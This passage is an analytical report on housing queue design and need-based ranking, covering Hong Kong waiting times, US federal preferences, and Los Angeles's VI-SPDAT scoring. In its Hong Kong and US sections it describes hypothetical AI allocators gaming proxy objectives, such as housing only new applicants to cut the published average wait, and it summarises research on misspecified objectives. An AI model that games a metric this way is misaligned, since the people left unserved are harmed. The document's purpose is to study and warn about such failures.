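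Suppose v/c is six. An A home comes up every second period on average, so the first person holding out for one expects to wait two periods, the second four, the third six and the fourth eight. If the agency offers the fourth person a B, she takes it, because eight is more than six. Demand for A homes matches supply over time, but a run of B homes, or of applicants who prefer A, can still leave a fourth person wanting an A. In the long run, one home in eight goes to somebody who wanted the other kind.

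By taking the B, she avoids a long wait but passes it on to someone else. If she had declined, the B would have gone to someone further down the list who wanted it, and that person would have stopped waiting instead. Each home ends one person's wait no matter who accepts it, so her choice doesn't change the total waiting, only how well the homes match the people in them.

Leshno's remedy is to put everyone who declines a home into a pool for the kind they want, and to draw a name at random from the pool when a home of that kind becomes available. For the same example, the expected waits in the model are these for people who join the pool when zero, one, two or three others are already in it.

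| Others already holding out | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In order of joining | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Random draw from the pool | 3.9 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 5.8 |

The average wait is five periods in both rows, as Little's law implies. But under the random draw nobody expects to wait more than six periods, so the fourth person also holds out for an A. The share of homes that go to the wrong people falls from one in eight to one in ten.

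Hiding information can reduce it further, to one in twelve. The agency tells an applicant only whether holding out is worthwhile, so people further back go by the average wait instead of their own. Many social housing offices already keep list positions secret, according to *Optimal Queue Design* (2023). Leshno is wary of relying on secrecy, because applicants who learned their position elsewhere, such as from an online forum, would do better than the rest.

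The random draw also has a drawback, because some people will see one newcomer after another get a home before they do. Leshno simulates a version that gives priority to anyone overtaken a set number of times, and finds that even a low limit preserves most of the benefit.

He concludes that agencies with long lists should encourage people to turn down homes that don't suit them. All nine American housing authorities whose rules he examined penalise refusals, as Singapore does. His argument assumes that waiting the same length of time harms everyone equally. If a woman renting a damp flat turns down a home and the next person in line is sleeping in a car, her refusal does even more good than he says. If she is the one sleeping in a car and the next person is renting the damp flat, the extra wait harms her much more than the shorter wait helps the other person.

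### Fairness, price and performance

People in Hong Kong use waiting time to argue about whose turn it is, to choose between districts and to judge the government, and each of these uses needs a different figure.

An applicant who registered in 2019 has a reasonable claim, in fairness, to come before someone who registered in 2022. The claim is strongest when their needs are similar and both could have registered at the same time. The second condition fails in Leshno's example of daycare places, for which local parents can sign up years ahead but parents who have just moved to the area can't. Strict seniority can also make people's chances of being served very unequal, and *Equity and Efficiency in Dynamic Matching* proves that fixed points for time waited make those chances more unequal than any other rule that favours earlier arrivals.

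When applicants can choose between options with different waits, as they could in Cambridge, they weigh how much they want each option against how long it takes to get. Near the front of the Hong Kong list, people who choose the New Territories wait over a year and a half less than those who choose other districts. A family needs to know the expected wait for each option to make this choice, and the composite is little use for that. In the year to June 2026 it was 4.8 years, but the wait was about six years for an ordinary urban flat and about two for Light Public Housing in the New Territories.

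Waiting time is measured as an average over all the households an agency has served, so an applicant who chooses a longer wait for a better location counts against the government. About a third of the households that got homes in 2025 had changed their choice of district after registering, some to a district with a longer queue. The Housing Bureau calculates that the composite waiting time would have been 4.9 years instead of 5.1 without the households that changed district. Leaving out the 55% whose circumstances had changed, often because the family had grown, would have brought it down to 4.4.

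An agency that cared only about average waiting time could therefore shorten it by taking away applicants' choice of home, as in Waldinger's simulations for Cambridge, even though tenants would value their homes less.

Serving urgent cases first also doesn't improve the average wait. In the invented queue, half of the applicants are urgent. Suppose a year of waiting harms them three times as much as it harms the others. If everyone waits five years, each year's 24,000 new applicants suffer harm equal to 240,000 ordinary years of waiting. If the urgent half wait one year and the rest wait nine, the total is 144,000. The average wait is five years in both cases, so an official judged by it has no reason to put urgent applicants first.

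An AI allocator instructed to minimise Hong Kong's published measure could do much worse. In the invented queue, it could give each year's 24,000 homes to that year's 24,000 new applicants. The average wait of people who got homes would fall below one year and stay there, while the 120,000 households already on the list would never get one. This would be a specification failure, because the measure leaves out the waiting of people who have not been housed.

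Hong Kong's officials have not done this. About two in five of the households that got homes in 2025 had waited more than six years, and housing them raised the average wait. An AI allocator's objective would need to include the claims of people still in the queue, for instance as a limit on how long anyone can go without an offer.

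## United States federal rules: need preferences and the concentration of poverty

In 1979 the US Congress told local housing authorities to give priority to people with serious housing problems. Critics later blamed these preferences for filling public housing with very poor tenants, and Congress repealed them in 1998. The preferences may have done damage even though they favored people in need, because they didn't account for how tenants affect one another.

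### Limits on refusals

Federal officials had already tried in the 1960s to change who lived in which building. Many authorities, especially in the South, ran separate projects for Black and white tenants. After the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the federal government let them switch to "freedom of choice" plans, under which applicants named the project they wanted. According to Wolf and Shriver's *De Facto Segregation in Low-Rent Public Housing* (1968), Louisville, Kentucky, had adopted such a plan in 1957 but dropped it because the projects stayed largely segregated. In a dissertation on Baltimore, Patenaude finds that free choice did little to reduce segregation there either.

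In February 1967 the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) announced a stricter rule. An authority would offer each applicant a flat in whichever project had the most vacancies, and anyone who declined three offers would go to the bottom of the list. Providence's rule, described earlier, is a harsher version that allows only one offer.

*Young v. Pierce* (1985), a ruling by the federal district court for East Texas, quotes an internal HUD review that explains the reasoning behind the 1967 rule. HUD assumed that in many cities Black projects had long waiting lists and white projects had none. Black applicants would therefore get offers in white projects, and HUD expected these offers to overcome their reluctance to move there. HUD did not design the rule to bring white tenants into Black projects.

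Wolf and Shriver saw a weakness in allowing three offers, because an applicant who can safely refuse twice can wait for a building with the racial mix he prefers. Leshno's argument for letting people turn down unsuitable homes relies on the assumption that their reasons deserve respect, but some white applicants considered a home unsuitable because the neighbours were Black. If a system had maximised match quality as applicants judged it, it would have helped keep the projects segregated.

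The Texas court found that 199 of 219 federally assisted sites in 36 counties housed predominantly one race, and 121 of them housed only one. The rule's design was only part of the problem. Some authorities kept no waiting list, and the one in Gilmer kept separate lists by race, so the required order of offers was mostly not followed in practice. HUD also told the court that it had offered about 2,200 Black applicants and tenants the chance to be the first of their race in a project, and that only 16 had accepted. Those who declined may have badly needed a home but been afraid to live there.

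### Three kinds of need

The 1979 preferences covered households that had severe rent burdens, lived in very poor housing or had been displaced by government action, according to research that Been and colleagues cite. Congress had already put displaced families first in 1949, and from 1961 it also told authorities to consider housing conditions and urgency.

According to HUD's *Preferences for Admission to Assisted Housing* (1994), an applicant qualified for a preference by being involuntarily displaced, by living in substandard housing or a homeless shelter, or by paying more than half of the family's income in rent. These were yes-or-no tests, so a family paying 51% of its income and a family paying 90% both passed. A housing authority that wanted to distinguish between them had to add its own ranking.

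The tests were proxies for need, and HUD knew that applicants could change their behavior to pass them. It required a family to have paid the high rent for at least 90 days, so that nobody could qualify by briefly renting an expensive flat. The tests also missed people like Ben, sleeping on his brother's sofa, who would probably have failed all three unless someone had forced him out of his last home.

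Overcrowding didn't count either, unless an authority chose to include it. HUD also left it out of the national count of "worst case" housing needs in its 1997 report to Congress, because it did not automatically give a household a federal preference. The share of very-low-income renters in overcrowded homes rose from 6.8% to 7.9% between 1993 and 1995, but this had no effect on the official count.

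In 1990 Congress let housing authorities fill up to 30% of public housing places using local preferences instead of the federal ones, and in 1992 it raised the limit to 50%. It suspended the federal preferences in January 1996 and repealed them in the *Quality Housing and Work Responsibility Act* (1998). Authorities may now set their own priorities, but at least 40% of the households they admit to public housing must have incomes below 30% of the area median.

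Many authorities stopped ranking people by the kinds of need they had used before. In a 2009 survey of 25 authorities cited by Been and colleagues, 12 favoured applicants who were working or in training, while only two favoured those with high rent burdens or substandard housing.

### Poorer tenants and failing projects

According to *From Public Housing to Public-Private Housing* (Vale and Freemark, 2012), the first public housing went largely to working-class tenants who were barely poor. By the late 1990s, about 78% of newly available public housing was going to families with incomes below 30% of the area median, according to *Proposed Housing Legislation Would Divert Subsidies* (Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, 1998). Tenants had clearly become poorer, but these two observations don't show how much of the change came after 1979.

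The timing is clearer for neighbourhoods. Schill and Wachter's *The Spatial Bias of Federal Housing Law and Policy* gives census figures for the 100 largest cities. It counts people in areas of "extreme poverty", where at least 40% of residents are poor, and in "distressed" areas, which combine high rates of poverty, joblessness, public assistance and households headed by women.

| Residents of the 100 largest cities, in millions | 1970 | 1980 | 1990 |
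|---|---|---|---|
| In areas of extreme poverty | 2.7 | 3.8 | 5.5 |
| In distressed areas | 1.0 | 4.9 | 5.7 |

The population of the extreme-poverty areas grew by about 42% in the 1970s and 43% in the 1980s. In the distressed areas, more than four-fifths of the growth over the two decades came before 1980. These figures cover all residents, not just public housing tenants, but they show that poverty was concentrating quickly before the preferences could have had much effect.

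Schill and Wachter cite a 1979 report that classed 15% of the public housing stock as "troubled". In 1992 a national commission classed 6% as "severely distressed", but the two measures differ, so we can't tell from them whether conditions improved. Most projects avoided severe distress even though the preferences applied nationwide. HUD's *The Location and Racial Composition of Public Housing in the United States* reports that 28% of tenants lived in areas where at least 40% of people were poor, while 23% lived where fewer than 10% were.

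### Siting, rents and repairs

Schill and Wachter blame much of the concentration of poverty on where the projects were built. After a court ruled in 1935 that the federal government could not take land for such housing, Congress left ownership and siting to local bodies, and many suburbs chose not to take part. The Housing Act of 1937 also required authorities to eliminate one substandard home for every new one, at the urging of property interests that feared competition, so a suburb without slums could be unable to build. City land was expensive, so authorities often built towers, where lifts broke down and parents couldn't watch their children outside. Tenants who could afford to leave often did. More than 85% of public housing dates from before 1979, so the preferences can't have affected where most of it was built.

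Eligibility rules also contributed to the concentration of poverty, since the 1937 Act reserved public housing for families "in the lowest income group". Working families had also abandoned public housing for homes in the growing suburbs by the 1960s, according to Downsizing Government's *Public Housing and Rental Subsidies*, a critical account from the libertarian Cato Institute.

The same account calls the cap on rents the turning point. Congress limited rents to 25% of a tenant's income, and later 30%, which cut authorities' revenue and left less for maintenance. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Public Housing* also reports concern that federal funding and restricted rents together have not covered major repairs. Tying rent to income also gives better-off tenants a reason to leave, because at 30%, a family that earns $10,000 more a year pays $3,000 more for the same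 flat.

The preferences probably made these problems worse. A needier tenant usually pays less rent, and unless federal funding covers the difference, the authority has less to spend on repairs. Tenants with alternatives then move out, and the preferences help determine who replaces them. Because these causes reinforce each other, there is no natural way to say how much each one contributed.

In Waldinger's simulations for Cambridge, giving priority to low-income applicants cut tenants' average income by about a quarter. But the federal preferences ranked people by housing problems, not income, and affected only new admissions. They also applied everywhere, so there is no comparison group of authorities without them. They probably lowered the average income of public housing tenants somewhat, but they did not start the concentration of poverty, and the evidence is too weak to estimate what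 percentage of it they caused.

### Scoring households one at a time

The preferences could have been badly designed even if they caused only a small part of the decline. They scored each household separately, but life in a building also depends on who else lives there. In 1987 the sociologist William Julius Wilson argued that children who see few employed adults grow up with weaker ties to work. Schill and Wachter report that studies consistently link concentrated poverty to teenage births, dropping out of school and reliance on welfare, though researchers disagree about the mechanism. Most such evidence is open to the objection that families in very poor areas also differ from other families in ways that could explain these outcomes.

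Suppose that neighbours matter. Two buildings hold 100 households each, and half of the 200 households are very poor. Let s be the share of a building's households that are very poor, and suppose each household in the building suffers a loss of ks, for some constant k. If all the very poor households live in one building, the total loss is 100k. If the agency divides them evenly between the buildings, each of the 200 households loses 0.5k, so the loss is spread over more households but the total is still 100k.

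Now suppose the loss is ks², so that harm grows faster as poverty becomes more concentrated. Dividing the very poor households evenly then cuts the total loss from 100k to 50k. One study that Schill and Wachter cite, by Jonathan Crane, supports this version, finding that school dropout rates rose exponentially as the share of neighbours with high-status jobs fell. Another, by Rebecca Clark, found a link between poverty and dropping out but no support for the idea that behaviour spreads by contagion.

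The same people get homes whether the agency spreads very poor households across projects or puts them together in one, so a score based only on each household's need is the same for both assignments. HUD recognised a version of this problem in 1994, when it warned that preferences designed for a programme whose participants live all over a city could have a very different, and discriminatory, effect in a single project.

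The U.S. Code's *Low-income housing assistance* lists "promoting economically mixed housing" as a purpose of the main rent subsidy programme. Under the 1994 rules, public housing authorities also had to seek a "broad range of incomes" in each project, but they could not choose a higher-income family over a poorer one further up the list, except when using their limited share of local preferences. Federal law therefore aimed for mixed-income housing but restricted the most direct way to achieve it.

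### The case for housing the neediest

Defenders of need-based priority reply that the programme's purpose was to house people in need. In 1995, HUD counted 5.3 million households with worst-case needs, meaning very-low-income renters without housing assistance who paid more than half of their income for housing or lived in very poor conditions. HUD reported that more than three-quarters of them had incomes below 30% of the area median. For every 100 renters that poor, there were only 44 homes they could afford that were either vacant or already occupied by someone in the group.

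When a housing authority gives a flat to a better-off family to mix incomes, a poorer family goes without it. If an authority cut the share of very poor families among its new tenants from 78% to the legal minimum of 40%, 38 fewer very poor families would get a home for every 100 vacancies. The building's poverty rate would fall, but only because it would leave out the families turned away, who would be just as poor as before.

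Spreading very poor tenants across buildings avoids excluding anyone, but it can't do much if most tenants in every building are very poor. As another option, HUD suggested favouring working families without raising income limits. Among families with children whose incomes were between 21% and 30% of the area median, 63% relied mainly on earnings, so an authority could admit employed tenants who were still poor. This would still exclude some people in great need. The 1994 rules extended any preference for workers to elderly and disabled people, but a mother who couldn't find childcare had no such protection.

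### When an incomplete objective does harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a theorem about a machine whose objective, the proxy, includes only some of the attributes of the world that a person cares about. The person's true utility, U, rises with every attribute. All the attributes draw on a shared resource, so once it runs out, getting more of one means getting less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The machine keeps pushing the proxy towards the highest value it can reach.

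If this process converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could reduce it further and use the freed resources to raise the proxy.

This may do no harm if the floor is high. Their main theorem gives two conditions under which it must do harm. The first is that, for any level of utility u, the set of possible states with utility of at least u is compact, which here means closed and bounded. Roughly, anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction must eventually reach a state that is either impossible or worse than u. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. Under these conditions, pursuing any fixed proxy eventually lowers true utility to u or below, however low u is. If the first condition fails, this guarantee does not hold for at least one incomplete proxy.

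Conditions close to diminishing returns are sufficient for compactness. Each attribute contributes separately to utility and to resource use, the resources needed for each additional unit of it never shrink towards zero, and the utility gained per unit of resource falls towards zero as the attribute grows.

The following example meets these conditions. Let n be how well an agency serves need and m how healthy the mix of tenants is, with n + m at most 4. Let U = −2^(−n) − 2^(−m), so each further gain in either attribute is worth less than the last. Only differences in U matter. The agency starts at n = 1 and m = 3, and its objective includes only n.

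| Need served (n) | Tenant mix (m) | True utility (U) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −0.63 |
| 2 | 2 | −0.50 |
| 4 | 0 | −1.06 |
| 8 | −4 | −16.00 |

At first, raising the proxy also raises true utility, because the agency had been neglecting need. Past n = 2, every gain in the proxy lowers true utility, and the loss has no limit if m can keep falling. If m can't fall below 1, the agency stops at n = 3, where U is back at its starting value of −0.63.

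### How well the theorem fits public housing

Like the model, the housing preferences left out something that mattered. The number of flats was also limited, so admitting more very poor families to a building left fewer places there for anyone else. To the extent that poorer tenants brought in less rent, admitting them left less money for upkeep.

The trade-off was less strict than in the model, though. An authority that had put most of its poorest tenants in a few towers could have improved the mix of incomes there by moving some of them to its other buildings, without housing fewer poor tenants overall. In the model's terms, it had not yet used its resources fully.

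Housing authorities also never optimized the proxy fully. The three preferences were yes-or-no tests, so an authority gained nothing by finding a family with an even higher rent burden. Turnover limited how quickly the mix of tenants could change, and after 1992 authorities could use local priorities for half of admissions. An AI allocator that ranked every applicant on a continuous score would do much more damage to any goal the score left out.

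The floor is the hardest condition to judge. The share of very poor tenants in a building can't exceed 100%, so the mix of tenants alone can't cause the unlimited losses in the theorem. Losses could still be large if a very poor building becomes dangerous or uninhabitable, but the 1992 figure of 6% suggests that this was far from usual. The history therefore fits the model's warning about omitted attributes better than the conditions for guaranteed harm.

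Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study remedies. One is to let the machine improve the proxy only in ways that leave everything else unchanged, which is hard without a list of what else could change. Another is to keep revising the proxy. If the machine doesn't waste resources, an objective made up of the attributes that currently matter most improves true utility for a while, but the person must update it before conditions change too much. Congress revised its objective, but took 11 years to make the first of the changes described above. The 1998 law that repealed the preferences also introduced the 40% minimum, which limits how far authorities can pursue income mixing at the expense of the poorest.

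A related theorem concerns objectives that reward the wrong thing rather than leave something out. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can reach a valuable final goal only by passing through an intermediate state. The final goal is worth M, but after reaching it the agent must spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. Suppose the proxy objective mistakenly gives the intermediate state a reward of M/20 per period. The agent then earns more proxy reward, on average, by staying there forever than by reaching the final goal less than once every 20 periods.

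Supporters of income mixing see it as a means to safer buildings and better prospects for tenants' children. An AI allocator rewarded for the mix itself could raise its score by admitting richer applicants, even if neither outcome improved.

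## Los Angeles: a vulnerability questionnaire used to rank people for housing

In 2012, fourteen years after Congress repealed the federal preferences, HUD went back to ranking people by need, this time for homelessness programmes. It has since required the local bodies that receive its homelessness funding to use coordinated entry and put the most vulnerable people first. Los Angeles had begun building such a system in 2010 with pilots on Skid Row, and by 2014 it covered the whole county. According to Home For Good's *Coordinated Entry System*, the organisers wanted one assessment tool for ranking people and matching them to housing.

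Los Angeles chose the VI-SPDAT (Vulnerability Index–Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool) to rank people for housing. A high score could lead to permanent supportive housing, a subsidised home with support services and no time limit, and a mid-range score to rapid rehousing, temporary help with rent.

### How the points add up

The VI-SPDAT dates from 2013, when its makers merged two existing tools (Moses and Oliva, 2022, *Looking Back at the VI-SPDAT Before Moving Forward*). One was an index of the risk of early death that the non-profit Community Solutions used in a campaign to house 100,000 people. The other was a screening form from the consulting firm OrgCode.

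An interviewer asks 35 questions about the person's housing history, health, drug use, contact with the police and daily life, and the answers are self-reported. According to The Markup's *How We Investigated L.A.’s Homelessness Scoring System* (2023), the answers are scored on 16 components, each worth zero or one point. People aged 60 or over get an extra point, so totals range from 0 to 17. Someone who has been beaten up and has also tried to harm themselves gets one point in total for both, the same as someone with no planned activities that make them happy. Four ambulance rides in six months earn one point, and further rides add nothing.

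Like Nashville's table of points, this sum implies a set of welfare weights, although the makers presented it as a screening device. They recommended no housing programme for a score of 0 to 3, an assessment for rapid rehousing for 4 to 7, and an assessment for permanent supportive housing for 8 or more.

### From screening to ranking

OrgCode maintains that it never designed the VI-SPDAT to decide who gets a home. In a January 2021 message, it said the survey was a triage tool, meant to be followed by a full assessment, and that the score should have been one of several pieces of information used to match people to housing. It pointed out that the survey is named a "Decision Assistance Tool", not a "Decision Making Tool".

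This is only partly convincing. Shasta County's copy of the tool's manual, *VI-SPDAT Manual*, describes the tool as a way to assess people's needs quickly and match them with the most appropriate support. Each band of scores also corresponded to a type of housing. The survey was free, many local databases already included it, and it was the only tool that HUD cited by name for coordinated assessment.

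More than 60% of the people Los Angeles assessed between 2015 and 2018 scored high enough for permanent supportive housing, but only about 12% got it within two years. Because far more people met the threshold of 8 than there were homes for, the staff who matched people to vacancies ranked them by total score. "We filter our 17s, our 16s, and 15s," one staff member says in The Markup's *L.A.’s Scoring System for Subsidized Housing* (2023). If nobody with those scores met a building's criteria, such as being a veteran, she moved down the list.

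The records fit her description. Fewer than 9% of adults who scored 11 had been matched with a permanent home and were waiting to move in, compared with more than 33% of those who scored 17. But the score was not the only factor. In the year to June 2020, 14% of people entering permanent supportive housing had no score, and another 5% had scored 7 or lower. Service providers could also ask for exceptions. One gave the example of a terminally ill cancer patient who might have scored low because they had not been homeless for long, but who clearly needed a home at once.

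### What a high score predicted

HUD described the VI-SPDAT as evidence-informed, not evidence-based, and its makers had not put it through rigorous statistical testing before communities adopted it. *Coordinated Entry System Triage Tool Research and Refinement* (Rice, Milburn, Vayanos and colleagues, 2023) reviews later tests by other researchers. A 2018 study by Brown and colleagues followed 1,495 adults in one Midwestern community. People with higher scores returned to homelessness services within two years somewhat more often, but the difference was not statistically significant. When people took the survey more than once, their scores were often inconsistent. In North Carolina, Thomas and colleagues compared the answers of 197 chronically homeless adults with established measures of trauma, physical and mental health, and substance abuse, and found only weak correlations.

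Rice and colleagues ran a much larger test. They linked 71,747 Los Angeles assessments from 2015 to 2018 with county records covering the next two years, and looked for "adverse events" such as hospital stays, jail or death. If we pick at random one person who had such an event and one who didn't, the first person has the higher survey score 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This probability, written as 0.54, is called the AUC.

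The survey predicted poorly even after the researchers accounted for the effect of housing. If high scorers got homes that kept them out of hospital, high scores would seem to predict little. The researchers therefore estimated what would have happened to the people who got housing without it. The AUC stayed between 0.535 and 0.541 whether they assumed that housing had no effect, a small effect or a large one.

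The questionnaire's makers could fairly reply that they never promised it would predict hospital stays or arrests. But there was little agreement on what a high score was supposed to predict, so no community could have held them accountable for predicting any other outcome.

### Who scored low

The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, obtained more than 130,000 survey records from the Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority, the joint city and county agency that oversees the system. The Markup counted how many people reached the highest-priority group, which for adults required a score of 12 or more.

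| | Adults, 2016–2022 | Under-25s, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 32% | 67% |
| Latino | 28% | 56% |
| Black | 26% | 46% |

The gaps shrank slightly but persisted when The Markup accounted for the year, the area, and people's age, sex and veteran status. They appeared across nearly the whole survey. Among adults, the widest gap was on substance use, where 35% of White people and 24% of Black people received the point.

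Lower scores could reflect lower vulnerability rather than bias, so Rice and colleagues looked only at people who later had an adverse event. For each person, they subtracted the risk implied by the score from 100%, so a 40% risk counted as a miss of 60%. The average miss was 54.4% for White people, 57.3% for Latino people and 60.0% for Black people. Black people who came to harm had therefore received lower scores beforehand, on average, than White or Latino people who came to harm.

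That is better evidence of bias than the raw gap, but it relies on the county's records of harm, which include sheriff's bookings. If officers arrest Black homeless people more readily for the same behaviour, some of the difference reflects policing rather than a flaw in the survey.

It is also unclear whether the lower scores kept Black people from getting homes. They made up 51% of those who got permanent supportive housing between 2016 and 2018, slightly more than their share of people assessed. The authority told The Markup that the bias did not carry over into placements. The Markup could not check this because the records didn't separate people housed through matching from people who found a home themselves. Placements may have been more even than the scores because staff did not rely on the score alone and case managers argued for clients who scored low.

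### Trust, secrecy and inflated scores

Agencies usually worry that applicants will exaggerate their needs, as Ben could by reporting a gain of 9 instead of 7, but people taking the VI-SPDAT could also understate theirs. Chantel Jones, a Black woman living in a Skid Row shelter, took the survey and scored too low for housing. A couple of years later she took it again with a case manager she trusted, and said more about her drinking and mental health. Her score went up, and about a year after that she moved into a studio flat.

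Dennis Culhane, a social policy researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Markup that Black people may be more hesitant to describe their dealings with doctors and police because the questions carry a stigma. That could explain part of the racial gap. Interviewers often asked about trauma, drugs and jail at the first meeting, and one client told Rice and colleagues about not realising that the meeting was an assessment.

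The authority told case managers not to reveal the score or how it worked. Its stated reason was that people might feel alienated if staff referred to them as numbers, not that they might game the survey. Secrecy could not stop interviewers from gaming it, because they knew what a high score was worth. A matcher said that some case managers were "notorious for everybody on their caseload being a 17". The Markup also found that the number of people jumped between scores of 7 and 8, where the guidance began to recommend permanent supportive housing. It did not investigate the cause, but one would expect such a jump if interviewers were raising scores to reach that threshold.

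Keeping the score secret also meant that people who didn't know they had one had no reason to ask for a new assessment, though anyone could. Two people with the same needs could therefore end up far apart on the list, depending on how much each had disclosed and how well their case managers knew the system.

### The makers give up on it

Community Solutions had warned in 2016 against treating the score as a substitute for human judgment. In December 2020 OrgCode announced, in *The Time Seems Right*, that communities should phase out the VI-SPDAT. OrgCode expected this to take a year or two, because so many communities had built their systems around the survey that dropping it at once might bring those systems to a halt. In a follow-up message, OrgCode accepted that the survey had not been designed with racial or gender equity in mind. It also complained that communities had used the survey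 however they wanted, and conceded that offering it as a free download with no required training was potentially a mistake.

Los Angeles kept using the VI-SPDAT survey because it had no replacement. San Diego was in the same position four years later. The Regional Task Force on Homelessness' *VI-SPDAT Messaging* (2025) still lists the survey as one part of the assessment for rapid rehousing and permanent supportive housing.

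### Choosing what to predict

Rice and colleagues led the redesign, called CESTTRR, from 2020 to 2023. They began by asking what vulnerability should mean, which the original survey had not defined. They presented the options to a planning group of agencies and funders and to a community board of 20 people, most of whom had been homeless.

One possible outcome to predict was death, but the available records captured only some deaths, and the people in those records were much more likely to be White than the system's current clients were. A score trained to predict the recorded deaths might have favoured White applicants even if its predictions were perfect. Another candidate was later contact with street outreach workers, but that missed other kinds of unstable housing.

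The groups settled on adverse events. A person counted as vulnerable if, within two years of the assessment, county records showed at least one of these:

- an emergency visit or inpatient stay at a county hospital
- a mental health crisis stabilisation
- a booking by the sheriff, or probation
- a diagnosis of a substance use disorder at a county facility
- death, as recorded by the coroner

This was an improvement on a score with no agreed outcome, because people could now argue about the list and test the survey against it. The list is still a proxy, though, and because it is a yes-or-no measure, one emergency room visit counts as much as dying. It also misses people who suffer without coming to the county's attention, such as a woman who sleeps in her car and avoids hospitals because she can't afford the bill.

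### Nineteen questions

The team then trained a simple model on the old answers, giving each question a whole number of points so that a case manager could still add up the score by hand. The model needed only nine questions. The community groups thought nine were too few to be credible and asked to restore others, which brought the total to 19 with little effect on accuracy.

A version trained only for accuracy still missed more of the risk for Black people than for White people. To close the gap, the researchers changed some of the outcomes in the training data. If people in the favoured group had suffered an adverse event despite a low predicted risk, the researchers relabelled them as not having had one. If people in the disadvantaged group had avoided an adverse event despite a high predicted risk, they were relabelled as having had one. The researchers repeated the relabelling and retraining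 until the gaps were below one percentage point, then tested the final model against the real outcomes.

| | AUC | Average miss, White | Average miss, Latino | Average miss, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VI-SPDAT | 0.54 | 54.4% | 57.3% | 60.0% |
| New points, accuracy only | 0.64 | 55.4% | 55.1% | 57.6% |
| Final version | 0.60 | 60.6% | 60.8% | 61.3% |

The final version is fairer by the chosen measure and somewhat more accurate than the VI-SPDAT. Of the tenth of people it ranks highest, 57% had an adverse event, compared with 49% under the old scoring. Racial bias fell from 5.9% to 0.7%, but mostly because the average miss rose for White people rather than falling for Black people. Readers given only those two bias figures would probably not expect this. The change can still help Black applicants, because a place in the queue depends on how one person's score compares with another's.

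The model also gave 14 points to one question, whether the police had detained the person for more than 24 hours in the past six months, and no more than three to any other. Bookings by the sheriff were part of the outcome, and a recent arrest is a good predictor of another one, which helps explain the high weight. The researchers cut it to five by hand so that the scoring would look sensible, after checking that accuracy and fairness held up.

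Even at five points, the question strongly affects who gets priority. The team recommended a priority flag for permanent supportive housing at 17 points, which about 5% of past clients would have reached. Based on the published points, a person who had not been detained recently would need more than four-fifths of all the other points to reach 17. Most of the people flagged would therefore probably have been detained in the past six months, which may not be what the community board had in mind when it chose the outcome.

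Any questionnaire of this kind also has limits. A model using about 100 pieces of information from county records reached an AUC of 0.83, and Allegheny County now uses administrative data instead of the interview.

### The pilot

The community board also rewrote the questions to make them clearer and less upsetting. The new script includes breaks after the hardest questions, an assurance that answering "yes" to a question about drugs won't lead to punishment, and a request that case managers not use the survey at a first meeting.

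Eighteen case managers from nine agencies tried the new survey with 49 clients in 2022 and 2023. Ninety-eight percent of the clients said they were comfortable with the process. Of the 30 who remembered taking the old survey, 55% thought the new one was better. One case manager had worked with two clients for more than a year and still learned new things about them.

The pilot tested whether people liked the survey and could not show whether it worked. The researchers did not keep the clients' answers, so all the accuracy figures above come from answers to the old questions. The new wording may well make the survey more accurate by getting people to disclose more. It should also push scores up, in which case more than 5% of people would reach 17 and the flag would mean less. For reasons like this, the researchers recommended checking the results regularly.

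### Why a fair ranking can produce an unfair allocation

Rice and colleagues stress that even a fair vulnerability score does not determine who should get which home. They cite a proof by Jo and colleagues that it is generally impossible to equalize both housing rates and rates of good outcomes across racial groups. Ranking by vulnerability alone will generally not equalize outcomes, even if the score is perfectly accurate and unbiased.

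An invented example shows why. Groups A and B each have 100 homeless people, and there are 40 homes. Without help, 50% of group A and 30% of group B would get out of homelessness. A home raises anyone's chance to 90%.

| Rule | Homes for A | Homes for B | A: leave homelessness | B: leave homelessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 20 | 20 | 58% | 42% |
| Equal outcomes | 4 | 36 | 52% | 52% |
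| Highest risk first | 0 | 40 | 50% | 54% |

The last rule uses an accurate estimate of each person's risk, yet it achieves neither kind of equality. Group A gets no homes because each of its members is slightly less likely to stay homeless than each member of group B. An agency may decide that this is right, but it has to make that decision itself, because improving the score won't settle the question.

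Ranking people by risk can also send homes to those who benefit less from them. If a home raised group B's chances only to 60%, each home would do more good in group A, but the ranking would still send all 40 to group B. The team therefore also used past Los Angeles data to test an algorithm that assigns housing by its expected effect.

### After the redesign

Los Angeles changed how it used the old score before it had a new one. By early 2024, the authority had stopped putting the highest scorers first, and anyone who scored 8 or higher could get priority, depending on other factors, according to The Markup's *L.A. Is Changing How It Scores Vulnerability of Unhoused People* (2024).

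The noise in the scores is a good case for replacing the ranking with a threshold. The difference between a 13 and a 16 may be due to who asked the questions, and it no longer has to determine who gets a home. But the threshold makes it more valuable to move from 7 to 8, where scores already showed a suspicious jump. If most people still score 8 or more, as they did in the earlier data, the threshold also leaves most of the choice to criteria that are harder to inspect than a sum of points. A Black applicant whom the survey underrates may do better or worse than under the old ranking, depending on how sympathetic the matcher is.

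In December 2024 the redesigned survey was still a pilot, according to Vox (2024). About 17,000 people were waiting for permanent supportive housing, and the county needed roughly four more places for every one it had.

The number of places may now fall. *Trump Administration Pauses Funding to LA Homeless Agency* (2026) reports that HUD suspended federal funding to the Los Angeles authority on 11 June 2026 over alleged fraud and widespread mismanagement. According to Scripps News' *Trump administration suspends nearly $200 million for LA’s main homeless agency* (2026), the freeze puts housing for thousands of people at risk.

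## Allegheny County: predicted jail stays and hospital visits as a measure of need

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, stopped using the VI-SPDAT in August 2020. Its replacement, the Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA), predicts harm from government records instead of people's own accounts of their troubles. The county's Department of Human Services (DHS) uses the score to rank homeless people for permanent supportive housing and rapid rehousing. In 2019, about 800 places opened up and more than 2,000 eligible households competed for them, according to the department's *Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026).

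### From county records to one score

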